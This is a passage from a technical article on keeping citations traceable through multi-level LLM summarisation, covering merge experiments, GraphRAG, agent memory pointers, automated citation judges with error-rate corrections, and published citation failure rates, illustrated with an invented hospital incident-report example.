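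They used 151 sets of US federal court documents and 194 recent novels, all over 100,000 tokens long, with expert-written summaries for comparison. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B summarised them in chunks of 8,000 tokens and then merged the results, with the same limit on the input to each merge. The experiment compared three ways of choosing source text to carry upwards:

- Extract: a small model trained for the task picks up to 20 important sentences.
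- Retrieve: a keyword search picks the passages that best match the summary, each about 100 tokens long.
- Cite: the language model puts a passage number after each sentence of its summary, and code keeps the passages with the most citations.

Each method came in two versions. In Support, the next merge receives the summaries and the chosen passages, with a prompt to take the gist from the summaries and use the passages "for proofreading only". In Replace, the next merge receives only the passages.

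Later merges select again, but only from the passages that earlier merges kept. An advantage of this is that the text passed up is always original. But if a first-level merge drops the sentence about silencing the alarm for two minutes, no later merge can use it to correct "switched off".

The main results below are PRISMA scores, where higher is better. PRISMA splits a summary and the expert's summary into single facts, uses a judge model to identify which facts the two share, and combines precision and recall.

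| Method | Court documents, 8B | Court documents, 70B | Novels, 8B | Novels, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over text cut to fit the window | 42.7 | 41.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 45.5 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 42.2 |
| Plain merging with citations | 43.0 | 47.3 | 35.1 | 38.8 |
| Extract-Support | 47.5 | 49.7 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve-Support | 46.1 | 49.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Cite-Support | 43.0 | 46.8 | 34.6 | 40.8 |
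| Extract-Replace | 41.9 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve-Replace | 41.8 | 43.8 | 23.3 | 25.4 |
| Cite-Replace | 36.3 | 40.6 | 20.3 | 21.8 |

Extract-Support came first in three columns and was 0.1 behind first place in the fourth. It beat plain merging by a modest 1.4 to 3.4 points. The gap looked larger in the hand check of one novel, with 72.7% of Extract-Support's claims correct, compared with 59.1% for plain merging.

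Cite was the weakest way to choose source text. Cite-Support did worse than plain merging in every column, so on this measure the extra passages didn't make up for whatever harm the citing did. Ou and Lapata blame the complex instructions, which ask the model to merge, proofread and cite all at once. This result is the least likely to hold for current models, which follow long instructions much better than Llama 3.1. The experiment is worth rerunning with a current model before anyone rejects citing because of it.

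The row for plain merging with citations matters most for tracing, because it is close to a one-level design. The model first summarizes each chunk, citing passages by number. Before each merge, code strips the existing citations, labels each sentence in the summaries to be merged, and asks the model to cite the new labels. If the code saves the old citations before stripping them, they form a complete chain of one-level pointers; otherwise, every trace from the final report stops at a model-written summary.

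The prompt has two weaknesses that a builder should avoid copying. Its wording refers to the "paragraph in the document" that each sentence corresponds to, although by then the labels belong to sentences in summaries. The format it shows also has a single label after each sentence, so a model that follows it closely will attach only one pointer to a sentence fused from three inputs, and the trace will lose the other two branches.

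Adding these citations lowered the PRISMA score by 0.9 to 3.4 points compared with plain merging. That suggests a small loss of content, at least for these models and this prompt. The experiment scored only the summaries, not the accuracy of the citations.

### Why copied text scores well

But the Replace methods did well on two other measures in the same experiment, SummaC and AlignScore, which compare a summary with the source text instead of with an expert's summary. With the 70B model on novels, Cite-Replace had the highest AlignScore of all nine methods (78.4, compared with 57.8 for plain merging) but the lowest PRISMA score (21.8, compared with 42.2).

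A Replace merge works directly from source passages, so its output stays close to their wording and scores well on a measure based on matching text in the source. Neither measure tests whether the summary covers what matters. When Ou and Lapata read the Replace summaries, they found them dwelling on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. Original passages also take more words than a summary to convey each event, so fewer events fit into a merge. Raising the limit on merges from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted Retrieve-Replace with the 8B model from 23.3 to 27.9 on novels, still far below the 38.4 of Retrieve-Support.

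Staying close to the source doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the hand check, only 48.8% of Extract-Replace's claims were correct, the lowest share of the five methods checked, although its AlignScore on novels was slightly higher than that of plain merging. Ou and Lapata suspect that the model makes mistakes when sentences lifted from different places appear side by side. One novel is too little evidence to be sure, but the result is a good reason not to judge a traceable summariser by source-based scores alone.

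Someone building a chain should keep the summaries for coverage and pass source text along with them for checking, though this makes every merge longer and more expensive.

### How GraphRAG shortens its references

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024) describes GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that answers questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. GraphRAG's references pass through several levels of model-written text.

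A model first reads the documents in chunks and briefly describes the entities in them (people, places, organisations), the relationships between entities, and optionally some factual claims. Code combines repeated mentions into a graph, and the model summarises the collected descriptions. An algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, then divides those into smaller ones. The model writes a report on each community. If a large community's records don't fit in the context window, the system replaces them with the shorter reports on its sub-communities until everything fits. To answer a question, the model writes partial answers from batches of reports, rates each answer for helpfulness, and merges the most helpful into a final answer.

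Most of the references point down only one level. Sentences in the answer cite community reports by number, and sentences in a report cite numbered entities, relationships and claims, or lower reports that the system has substituted for them. But a model also writes the entity descriptions, and each may combine text from many chunks. A reader who follows the references from the answer to a report and then to an entity still needs a link from that entity to the chunks that mention it to reach a source document.

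The published prompts confirm that long reference lists get cut. The prompts for community reports, partial answers and final answers all include the rule "Do not list more than 5 record ids in a single reference", with an instruction to give the five most relevant ids and add "+more". The worked example for a community report cites relationships 37, 38, 39, 40 and 41, "+more". The input lists only one other relationship, number 43, so writing out its id would have been shorter than writing "+more".

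Shortening the list of references is a reasonable way to keep a page tidy for a reader, but here it also determines what the next merge receives. The final prompt requires the model to preserve all the references in the partial answers but list no more than five. A sentence with 18 inherited references can't satisfy both requirements. If the model obeys the limit, 13 references vanish from the answer and can't be recovered from the text. Conclusion B, with 30 reports, would lose 25. A designer can avoid this loss by storing the full list outside the text and shortening it only on the reader's screen.

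The prompts for answers also ask the model to "incorporate any relevant general knowledge", while telling it to leave out anything without supporting evidence. General knowledge has no record number, so a sentence based on it must either go uncited or cite a report on the same subject that isn't its source. The miscitation is worse because it looks like support.

Edge and colleagues tested whether answers were comprehensive, varied and useful, but those tests don't measure how often the references were correct. In one published comparison, the judge model graded GraphRAG's answer favorably for citing specific data sources, as a sign of diverse evidence, but an answer with the wrong reference numbers could get the same praise.

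### Pointers in the memory of AI agents

Recent work on agent memory has tested pointers more directly. An assistant that talks to someone for months can't reread everything, so it stores summaries and consults those. The problem is the same as with incident reports, except that new sources keep arriving.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, which stores the conversation in immutable pages of about 1,000 tokens and writes short summaries that point to those pages. A small model decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question. If not, the system opens the pages they point to and, if necessary, searches further.

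On LoCoMo, a test with 1,540 questions about long conversations, this method answered 85.1% correctly, compared with 75.5% using the summaries alone and 87.3% when always consulting the pages. Lost information caused most of the errors made with summaries alone. The needed fact was missing from the retrieved summaries in 41.3% of these errors, and the wording had become too general in another 28.8%, as when "Sweden" turned into "her home country". Conclusion A's "one ward" lost detail in the same way.

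So access to the sources clearly helps, but it is much less clear that pointers work better than searching the pages afresh. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a version that had no pointers and instead ran a keyword search over all the pages whenever the summaries weren't enough. It scored 83.6%, 1.5 points less than the version with pointers. On the questions for which each version consulted the pages, accuracy was 81.7% with pointers and 77.5% without.

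Chance could explain most of this 1.5-point gain, judging by the counts in the appendix, although the paper concludes that pointers consistently improve performance. On questions where both versions consulted the pages, the version with pointers was right 31 times when the other was wrong, and the reverse happened 25 times. If pointers made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. Where both versions answered from summaries alone, and so never used the pointers, the split was 16 to 10, which is the same net gain of 6. The whole gain is about 23 questions, so roughly half of it must come from questions where only one version consulted the pages. But the model that decides whether to consult them sees only the question and the summaries.

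Pointers can still be useful despite this result. A keyword search may do well on personal conversations, where names and events are distinctive, and worse on a thousand incident reports that all mention pumps and alarms. The experiment also tested only finding a page that answers a question, which is different from showing which page a summary came from.

TierMem's way of assigning pointers is worth borrowing without its two fallbacks. As in CAMS, the model supplies a quotation with each fact, and code finds where the quotation came from. If the code can't find the quotation, CAMS discards the claim, but TierMem points to the page that shares the most keywords with the fact. TierMem may also match the quotation against a page's summary instead of the page itself, though a summary should never count as evidence for itself. Either fallback can attach a working pointer to a fact that the page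 doesn't support.

The system also writes new facts back into its summaries so that it needs to consult the pages less often for later questions. If a new fact adds detail to an existing entry, the model rewrites the entry, and the new version keeps the pointers from both the old entry and the new evidence. No step removes pointers that the new wording no longer needs. An entry that the system updates many times could therefore collect a long list of pages, with no record of which page each detail came from.

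### A proof that links lead back to sources

*Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes MHG-Mem, a memory system with one-level pointers for assistants that handle images as well as text. MHG-Mem extracts single facts from each round of conversation and groups those about the same person or object. It then writes records of changes, such as the candidate colour for a living room going from sage green to terracotta. Each state in a record points to one fact, and each fact points to the original round, with its images.

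The paper, from October 2026, proves what it calls source recoverability. Write F(z) for the set of facts that a record z cites, and ρ(f) for the round that fact f came from. The recorded sources of z are then

Src(z) = {ρ(f) : f ∈ F(z)}

The proposition requires that every cited fact exist and come from a round still in the archive, and that the stored links from z lead to exactly the facts it cites. If both conditions hold, following the links from z to its facts, and from those facts to their rounds, recovers exactly Src(z).

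The links from z give F(z) by the second condition, and applying ρ to each member of F(z) gives Src(z) by definition. Updates preserve this property because the archive only grows, surviving records keep their facts and the rounds of those facts, and new records must pass the same checks before the system stores them. The memory starts empty, so the property holds after every update.

The same reasoning applies to taller trees. If every sentence in the hospital's summaries has valid links one level down, and nobody deletes anything, then following the links from conclusion A will reach exactly its recorded sources. Once someone removes report 23 from the archive, this guarantee fails for every conclusion that relies on it.

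Tang and colleagues claim only that the recorded evidence can be accessed, not that the extracted facts are accurate or the summaries are true. Like the guarantee in CAMS, their claim covers the pointers to the evidence but not whether the evidence supports the summaries.

The system's handling of changes is more useful in practice than the proof. It treats the change records as disposable. When new facts arrive about an object, it regenerates that object's records and leaves the facts and original rounds untouched. Code also removes references to nonexistent facts during regeneration. Hospital staff following this approach would never edit a middle summary by hand. They would correct the source or the instructions and let the system rewrite every summary above it.

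Adding the links from change records to facts raised the average score across three memory tests from 71.7% to 73.3%, as graded by a judge model. All three scores rose, which is somewhat better evidence than TierMem's. Removing the tool that opens the original conversation and images had a larger effect, lowering the score by 3.4 points. As in TierMem, being able to read the sources seems to matter more for accuracy than how the system reaches them.

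### A procedure for each merge

A builder can combine the sound parts of these systems as follows. Nobody has tested this exact combination.

1. Give every source span and every summary sentence a permanent identifier, such as "summary 6, sentence 2, version 1". When a summary changes, its sentences get new identifiers, and code never reuses an old one.
2. In the prompt, put a short code after each input sentence, and store a table that links these codes to the permanent identifiers. Random codes such as "k7q" are safer than consecutive numbers, because an invented code will rarely match a real sentence.
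3. Tell the model to end each new sentence with the codes of all the sentences it used, copied exactly. Allow as many as it needs. If it may mark alternatives, treat codes without such a mark as needed together.
4. Let code check each marker against the table for that prompt, and not against the whole collection. A sentence from first-level summary 9 may exist, but if it wasn't in the input, the model can't have used it. If a marker doesn't resolve, reject the new sentence and ask again, then delete it if the second attempt also fails.
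5. Save the one-level links, and let code compute the inherited list of source spans from them. Shorten that list only for display.
6. Put codes on everything else in the prompt that contains facts, including any earlier summaries supplied as context, and don't invite general knowledge. If a sentence comes back without a marker, delete it or label it "no source" in the report, and never let a later merge use it as though it had one.

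## Checking automatically whether a cited text supports a claim

The merge procedure ensures that every sentence in the final report has pointers to some text. Deciding whether that text supports the sentence takes judgement, and a long report has too many sentences for people to check them all. Builders therefore give most of the checking to a judge model, which also makes mistakes.

### From report to verdicts

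An automatic check has four steps:

1. Split the report into sentences or atomic claims. Single facts make for a stricter test, as in CAMS, but the split has to keep hedges and speakers. If "a nurse thought the alarm was off" becomes "the alarm was off", the judge will test a different claim.
2. Decide which sentences need a citation. Gao and colleagues, whose 2023 benchmark ALCE scores citations automatically, treat every sentence as needing one, because nearly all of them carry information. A builder who exempts some sentences should fix the rule in advance, since exempting the hard ones raises the score.
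3. Collect the full cited text. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that cutting passages to a fixed length makes the share of unsupported claims look several times too high. They slide a window along the passage and count support found anywhere in it.
4. Ask the judge whether the text supports the claim, and ask nothing else in the same question.

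The last point comes from Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They asked models separately whether a web page was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim, but the prompt about relevance also mentioned supporting information. Six models disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions. Of those disagreements, 263 were about relevance, and they arose most often because the page was on the right topic but the claim was wrong.

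The human standard behind these checks is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the framework from Rashkin and colleagues that includes the "According to P, s" test. People first decide whether they can understand the sentence in its context, and only then whether the source supports it. By definition, the sentence passes if a typical listener would agree "with a chosen level of confidence", so whoever runs the check has to decide how much doubt to allow.

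### Recall and precision for five sentences

ALCE replaces the listener with a model. Let s be a sentence, C the texts it cites, and φ(text, s) the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the text supports s and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

- recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all texts in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.
- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0.

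Citation recall is the average of recall(s) over all sentences, and citation precision is the average of precision(c) over all citations. Here are both for five invented sentences about the hospital:

| Sentence | Cited reports | What the judge finds | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On one ward the infusion pump alarm had been switched off." | 23 | Report 23 supports it | 1 | 1 of 1 |
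| "One patient fell and another received the wrong drug." | 32, 40 | Each report supports half | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "At least one pump ran dry while its alarm was off." | 7, 23, 24 | Report 7 is enough alone; 23 and 24 are enough together | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| "Two patients waited over an hour for a doctor." | 14, 19 | The patient in report 19 waited 40 minutes | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| "Staff were tired." | none | Nothing to check | 0 | none |

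Recall is 3/5, or 60%. Precision is 4/8, or 50%.

The third sentence is conclusion C from the discussion of provenance, and it exposes a flaw in the precision formula. Report 23 can't support the sentence alone, and reports 7 and 24 support it without report 23, so the formula counts report 23 as irrelevant. It counts report 24 as irrelevant for the same reason, even though the two together are C's second justification. Gao and colleagues' instructions for human raters would have a person count both as partial support, which would raise precision to 6/8, or 75%. They acknowledge that their judge can't detect partial support and therefore scores precision lower than people do.

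### Entailment classifiers and general models

ALCE's judge is an entailment classifier called TRUE. Entailment classifiers are fairly small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The alternative is to ask a general language model whether the text supports the claim. Classifiers take little compute and give the same answer every time, while general models handle unfamiliar material better.

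*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested both on AttributionBench, a 2024 collection that combined four older datasets with human labels. Each method's score is how often it ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard entailment classifier scored 0.90 on short factual claims but only 0.53 on a set of long answers called LFQA. BERTScore, which measures only how similar two texts are, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers.

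Text length doesn't seem to explain the classifier's failure, because letting it read twice as much changed nothing and it beat all the other automatic methods on another set of long answers. Nor did every classifier of this type fail. MiniCheck, which was built for checking claims against documents, scored 0.85 on LFQA. Average performance on three of the datasets was a poor guide to the fourth, where the method chosen this way scored 0.17 lower, on average, than the best method for that dataset.

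Claude Opus 4.8, the general model in the comparison, did better than guessing on all four datasets, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 at about 100 times the cost. It failed to give a usable score for 15% of the items, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the classifiers. The extra cost hardly matters for a hospital with 64 reports. A builder with millions of claims could have a classifier check them all and send the doubtful cases to a larger model, after testing both on a sample of their own documents.

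A more expensive general model isn't necessarily a better judge. Leung and colleagues compared eight general models whose prices per decision differed by up to a factor of 49, and found no reliable difference in how well they judged whether a text supports a claim.

### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. ALCE's classifier agreed with people at a kappa of 0.70 on citation recall and 0.53 on citation precision.

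Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. Leung and colleagues' eight judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had kappas between 0.58 and 0.70 on support. Their deliberately difficult test used a single long report on 25 topics, with errors planted in about 60% of the cited claims. The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error, but also 18% to 47% of the good ones. The labels are not fully independent, because six models produced them before a person reviewed them, and two of those models were also judges.

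Other studies found both higher and lower agreement with human labels. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the small model GPT-4o mini reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority label of three annotators on five citation classification tasks. Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 AttributionBench items and found a kappa of only about 0.47 with the human labels. Both models were right about 90% of the time on the short factual claims and about 60% of the time on ExpertQA, a set where every method did badly. Accuracy evidently depends at least as much on the material being checked as on the model.

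Studies disagree on whether automatic judges are too strict or too lenient. Leung and colleagues' judges were mostly too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether the source fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was more lenient. Much of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Agreement rose to 75% without that system, which is a good reason to make claims understandable on their own before judging them.

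People also disagree with one another. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 88% of the claims they both saw, and three models agreed with one or the other annotator 80% to 95% of the time. On those claims, a judge model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other.

A single agreement figure can hide how differently two judges behave. Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same answers from AI research assistants, and the share judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the judges agreed well on which citations were good, but when one of them flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A published failure rate therefore means little without the judge's name and the prompt.

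### Correcting a measured failure rate

Suppose the hospital's system has produced 1,000 claims across many reports, and 10% of them are unsupported. The judge catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. It will therefore flag 170 claims, of which 80 are unsupported and 90 are supported. The measured rate of unsupported claims is 17% instead of 10%, and only 47% of the flags are correct. Most of the flags fall on supported claims because there are nine times as many of them.

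This judge also wrongly flags a smaller share of supported claims than many real judges do. Going by Leung and colleagues' scores, GPT-5.4-mini caught about 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones, the lowest such rate among the eight. With those error rates, the measured figure would be 25%.

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests undoes the distortion. Let θ be the true share of unsupported claims, c the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of good claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate r is then

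r = cθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f) / (c − f)

With the hospital's numbers, θ = (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 7/70 = 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in the same form. The formula assumes that the judge does better than guessing, meaning that c is larger than f.

The raw rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This judge's raw rate is right only when a third of all claims are unsupported. It is too high when fewer claims are unsupported and too low when more are. If 60% were unsupported, the judge would report 52%. Uncorrected scores therefore make good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

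To estimate c and f, people have to label some claims that the judge has also labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of labels. With 100 unsupported and 100 good claims labelled by hand, the 95% interval for the hospital runs from 0% to about 17%. Nearly all of the width comes from uncertainty about f, because f applies to 900 of the 1,000 claims. Labelling 160 good claims and 40 unsupported ones instead narrows the interval slightly, to between 2% and 17%.

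That is disappointing for 200 labels. If people checked 200 randomly chosen claims without a judge and found 20 unsupported, the interval would be about 6% to 15%. A judge is useful for flagging suspicious sentences, or when the same hand-labelled set can be reused for many reports. For a one-off estimate of the failure rate in a system like this, having people check a random sample will work better.

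Reusing the labels requires c and f to stay the same, and they often don't. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge checked whether answers were correct, not whether citations supported claims, but the formula is the same. The difference c − f, a measure of the judge's quality called Youden's J, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the result. A hospital that switches to a new summarising model should therefore label a new sample, even if it keeps the same judge.

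The correction can fail completely if the judge's error rates were measured on different material. One of Goo and colleagues' judges wrongly flagged 75% of supported claims on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, and flagged 97% of unsupported ones. On the assistants' answers, it flagged at most 18% of everything it checked. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an unsupported share of (18 − 75) / (97 − 75), or −259%. A share can't be negative, so the error rates from SciFact can't be right for the assistants' answers.

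Goo and colleagues offer a different safeguard, which limits how many unsupported claims go undetected. The judge gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags claims that score at or below a threshold chosen by the builder. To catch at least 90% of unsupported claims, the builder takes n claims that people have labelled unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold to the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 such claims, that is the 90th lowest score. A new unsupported claim is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

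The guarantee holds only if the new claims resemble the labelled ones. The team set its threshold using claims paired with other passages from the same paper, and these pairs are easy to reject. The same threshold caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage is on topic but doesn't justify the claim. It is better to set the threshold using real errors from the system's own output, even though more good claims will then need review.

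### How a claim can drift past every local check

When a merge turns "silenced" into "switched off", a local check on that merge can catch the mistake. A sentence can also pass the local check at every merge and still fail the end-to-end check against the source documents. In this invented chain, the wording becomes a little more certain at each step, and the percentages are rough readings of how likely each version makes the event sound:

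| Text | Wording | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| Report 23 | "I can't rule out that someone switched the alarm off" | 10% |
| First-level summary 6 | "Someone may have switched the alarm off" | 40% |
| Second-level summary 2 | "Someone probably switched the alarm off" | 70% |
| Final report | "Someone did switch the alarm off" | 100% |

Suppose the judge accepts any rewording that adds no more than 30 points. All three local checks pass, but the end-to-end check, which compares 10% with 100%, fails.

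A perfectly strict judge would prevent this, because if each text strictly followed from the one below it, the final sentence would follow from report 23. But practical judges allow some looseness, as the "chosen level of confidence" in AIS does, and in a chain the looseness adds up. Such looseness may come naturally to people. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* reports that one annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 flagged, and attributes this to borderline overstatements that the annotator was willing to let pass.

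Leung and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Their judges rejected nearly all the claims whose meaning the team had subtly changed. However, the judges also rejected many supported claims, and making them less strict to reduce these false alarms would probably lead them to accept more of the changed claims.

Ordinary mistakes also add up. If each merge distorts 3% of the sentences it passes on, about 9% will be wrong after three merges and 22% after eight, assuming no later merge corrects them. Even one layer of summaries can weaken citations. In Gao and colleagues' tests on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% when it wrote from five full passages and 68.9% from ten summarised ones. Its citation precision fell from 72.5% to 61.8%. On a set of open-ended questions, recall hardly changed.

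A local check can also fail when the end-to-end check passes. Suppose report 23 says that someone switched the alarm off, summary 6 says only that it "was off", and the final report says that someone switched it off. A local check fails somewhere between summary 6 and the final report, because the model added a detail that was missing from its input. The end-to-end check passes because that detail happens to match report 23.

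### What the checks cost

The hospital's tree has 84 links and 21 summaries, including the final report. Suppose each incident report has 500 words, each summary has 200 words in 10 sentences, and the judge makes one call per sentence.

| Check | Judge calls | Words the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion A, local, along its 3 links | 3 | 3,600 |
| Conclusion A, end-to-end, against report 23 | 1 | 500 |
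| Every sentence in the tree, local, covering all 84 links | 210 | 360,000 |
| Every final sentence, end-to-end, against 4 traced reports each | 10 | 20,000 |
| Every final sentence, end-to-end, against all 64 reports | 10 | 320,000 |

End-to-end checks against the traced reports cover the whole final report with by far the least reading. They depend on the trace, so a sentence may fail only because the trace points to the wrong report. Checking the failed sentences against all 64 reports then separates misattributed claims from unsupported ones, but it requires reading 32,000 words per sentence. Checking conclusion B requires all 64 reports from the start.

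Checking everything locally takes slightly more work than comparing every final sentence with the whole collection. Most of that work is at the bottom level, where the judge reads full reports, and much of it is spent on sentences that never reach the final report. Local checks are therefore most useful after an end-to-end check has failed, when someone needs to know which step to fix. Judging all ten sentences of a summary in one call would cut the reading to a tenth, but Leung and colleagues list the effect of batching on accuracy as an open question.

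The check in the last row of the table is impractical as a single call for much larger collections. With 65,536 reports, it would have to compare each final sentence with 33 million words. Splitting the reports across separate calls works for conclusion A, but a judge that sees one report at a time can't confirm a claim that depends on two.

### Judges that resemble the writer

If the same model writes the summaries and judges them, it may make the same mistake twice. A model that misreads "silenced" as "switched off" when writing will probably misread it again when judging. Models may also favour their own output, a bias that *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) lists among the known problems of judge models.

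Using a judge from another company is sensible, but doing so doesn't make its verdicts independent of the first judge's. When both accept a claim, the second verdict therefore adds less evidence than an independent one would. In Ding and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which come from different companies, agreed with each other far more (a kappa of 0.83) than with people (about 0.47). Among Leung and colleagues' eight judges, the two that agreed most with each other were an OpenAI model and a Google model.

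Circularity also arises when a system uses the judge to choose its output, whatever model wrote it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each ASQA question and kept the one that their classifier scored highest on citation recall. Recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by the classifier's measure, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% when people judged it, so nearly half of the measured gain came from choosing answers that suited the classifier. A builder should report results from a judge that was not used to write, select or repair the output, and have people check a sample of the sentences it accepted as well as those it flagged.

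### Repairing a sentence that fails

Any system can use the same repairs as CAMS: finding a better source, rewriting the sentence or deleting it. Goo and colleagues tested the search for a better source by giving each method the candidate passages from a paper and counting how often it ranked the right one first. An ordinary keyword search succeeded 69% of the time, and four language models ranged from 51% to 76%. A keyword search can't tell agreement from contradiction, because "the alarm was off" and "the alarm was not off" share nearly all their words. The judge therefore has to check the new passage before the system moves the pointer.

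A better pointer helps only if the evidence exists. In the answers that Goo and colleagues examined, most of the genuinely bad claims had no supporting passage available. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) shows the same limit in older models. A refining step, which can easily remove irrelevant citations but can't supply a missing source, raised GPT-3.5's citation precision by 15 points but its recall by only 0.4. Llama 2, however, gained about 12 points of recall.

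Repeated searching makes the system more likely to accept an unsupported claim. The hospital's judge misses 20% of unsupported claims. If the system tries five passages for an unsupported claim, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real errors aren't independent, and many passages are easy to reject, but a system that keeps searching until a passage is accepted will tend to find one that the judge gets wrong. A limit of two or three attempts is safer, and the builder should store the number of attempts with the pointer.

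Deletion works better, but it also removes good claims. If the hospital's system deletes all 170 flagged claims, it loses 90 good ones. Of the 830 that remain, 20 are unsupported, so the failure rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. Running the same judge again would show no failures, since it has already accepted every remaining claim. Goo and colleagues instead mark flagged sentences as unverified and leave them for a person to review, which is usually the better choice for a report that people will act on.

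Repairing only the final report can leave the source of the error in a lower summary. The system should start the repair at the lowest sentence that fails, regenerate the summaries above it, as MHG-Mem does with its change records, and rerun the end-to-end check.

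## How often citations fail in multi-document reports

Published failure rates for citations run from almost zero to more than 60%. The systems differ, but so do the things that researchers count. A citation can fail in four ways, shown here with invented errors from the hospital's final report:

- The source doesn't exist. The final report cites incident report 71, but the hospital has only 64.
- The source is off topic. A sentence about a pump alarm cites a report about a fall.
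- The source is on topic but doesn't support the claim. "Switched off" cites a report in which a nurse silenced the alarm for two minutes.
- The claim has no citation.

Suppose the final report has ten sentences. Six cite a report that supports them, and the other four each have a different one of these failures. Counting every sentence gives a failure rate of 40%. Leaving out the uncited sentence gives 3 in 9, or 33%. Also leaving out the sentence that cites report 71, because nobody can open that report, gives 2 in 8, or 25%. Counting only citations to missing reports as failures gives 1 in 9 cited sentences, or 11%.

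Much of the published evidence concerns deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested only whether the cited pages exist. *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026) scored separately whether each cited page exists, is relevant and supports the claim. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked support, but only for statements that had a citation. Liu and colleagues (2023), studying generative search engines, counted sentences, so a sentence without a citation also counted as a failure. The benchmark *DRACO* (2026) gives points for citing particular kinds of documents. For comparison with human writers, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and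 Jergas, 2025) pooled studies of how often medical authors misreport their sources.

The table turns all these results into failure rates.

| Study | Who wrote the text | What counts as a failure | Out of | Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Generative search engines | Citations don't fully support the sentence, or are missing | Sentences | People | 48.5% |
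| Du and colleagues, June 2025 | 4 deep research agents | Page doesn't support the statement | Distinct pairs of statement and page | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10–22% |
| Du and colleagues, June 2025 | 12 models with web search | Same | Same | Same | 6–61% |
| Baethge and Jergas, July 2025 | Medical authors | Source doesn't support the claim as stated | 32,074 quotations | People | 16.9% |
| *DRACO*, February 2026 | Best of 7 systems | Lost points for citation quality | Points available | Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
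| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 models and agents | Page doesn't load | 23,269 web addresses | Code | 5.4–18.5% |
| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | Same | Page doesn't load and has no archived copy | Same | Code | 3.0–13.3% |
| *Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026 | 11 frontier models | Page doesn't load | Pairs of sentence and page | Code | 0–6% |
| *Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026 | Same | Page is off topic | Same | A language model | 4–19% |
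| *Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026 | Same | Page doesn't support the facts | Same | A language model | 23–61% |

### Relevant pages, unsupported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified*, a team at the consultancy PwC connected 14 language models to web search and asked for reports on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, another test of web research. The team used code to split each report into sentences, pair each sentence with the pages it cited, and test whether the links worked. They then used a judge model to assess whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

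For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant. The pages supported the facts they were cited for much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a page on the right subject will therefore miss most of the failures.

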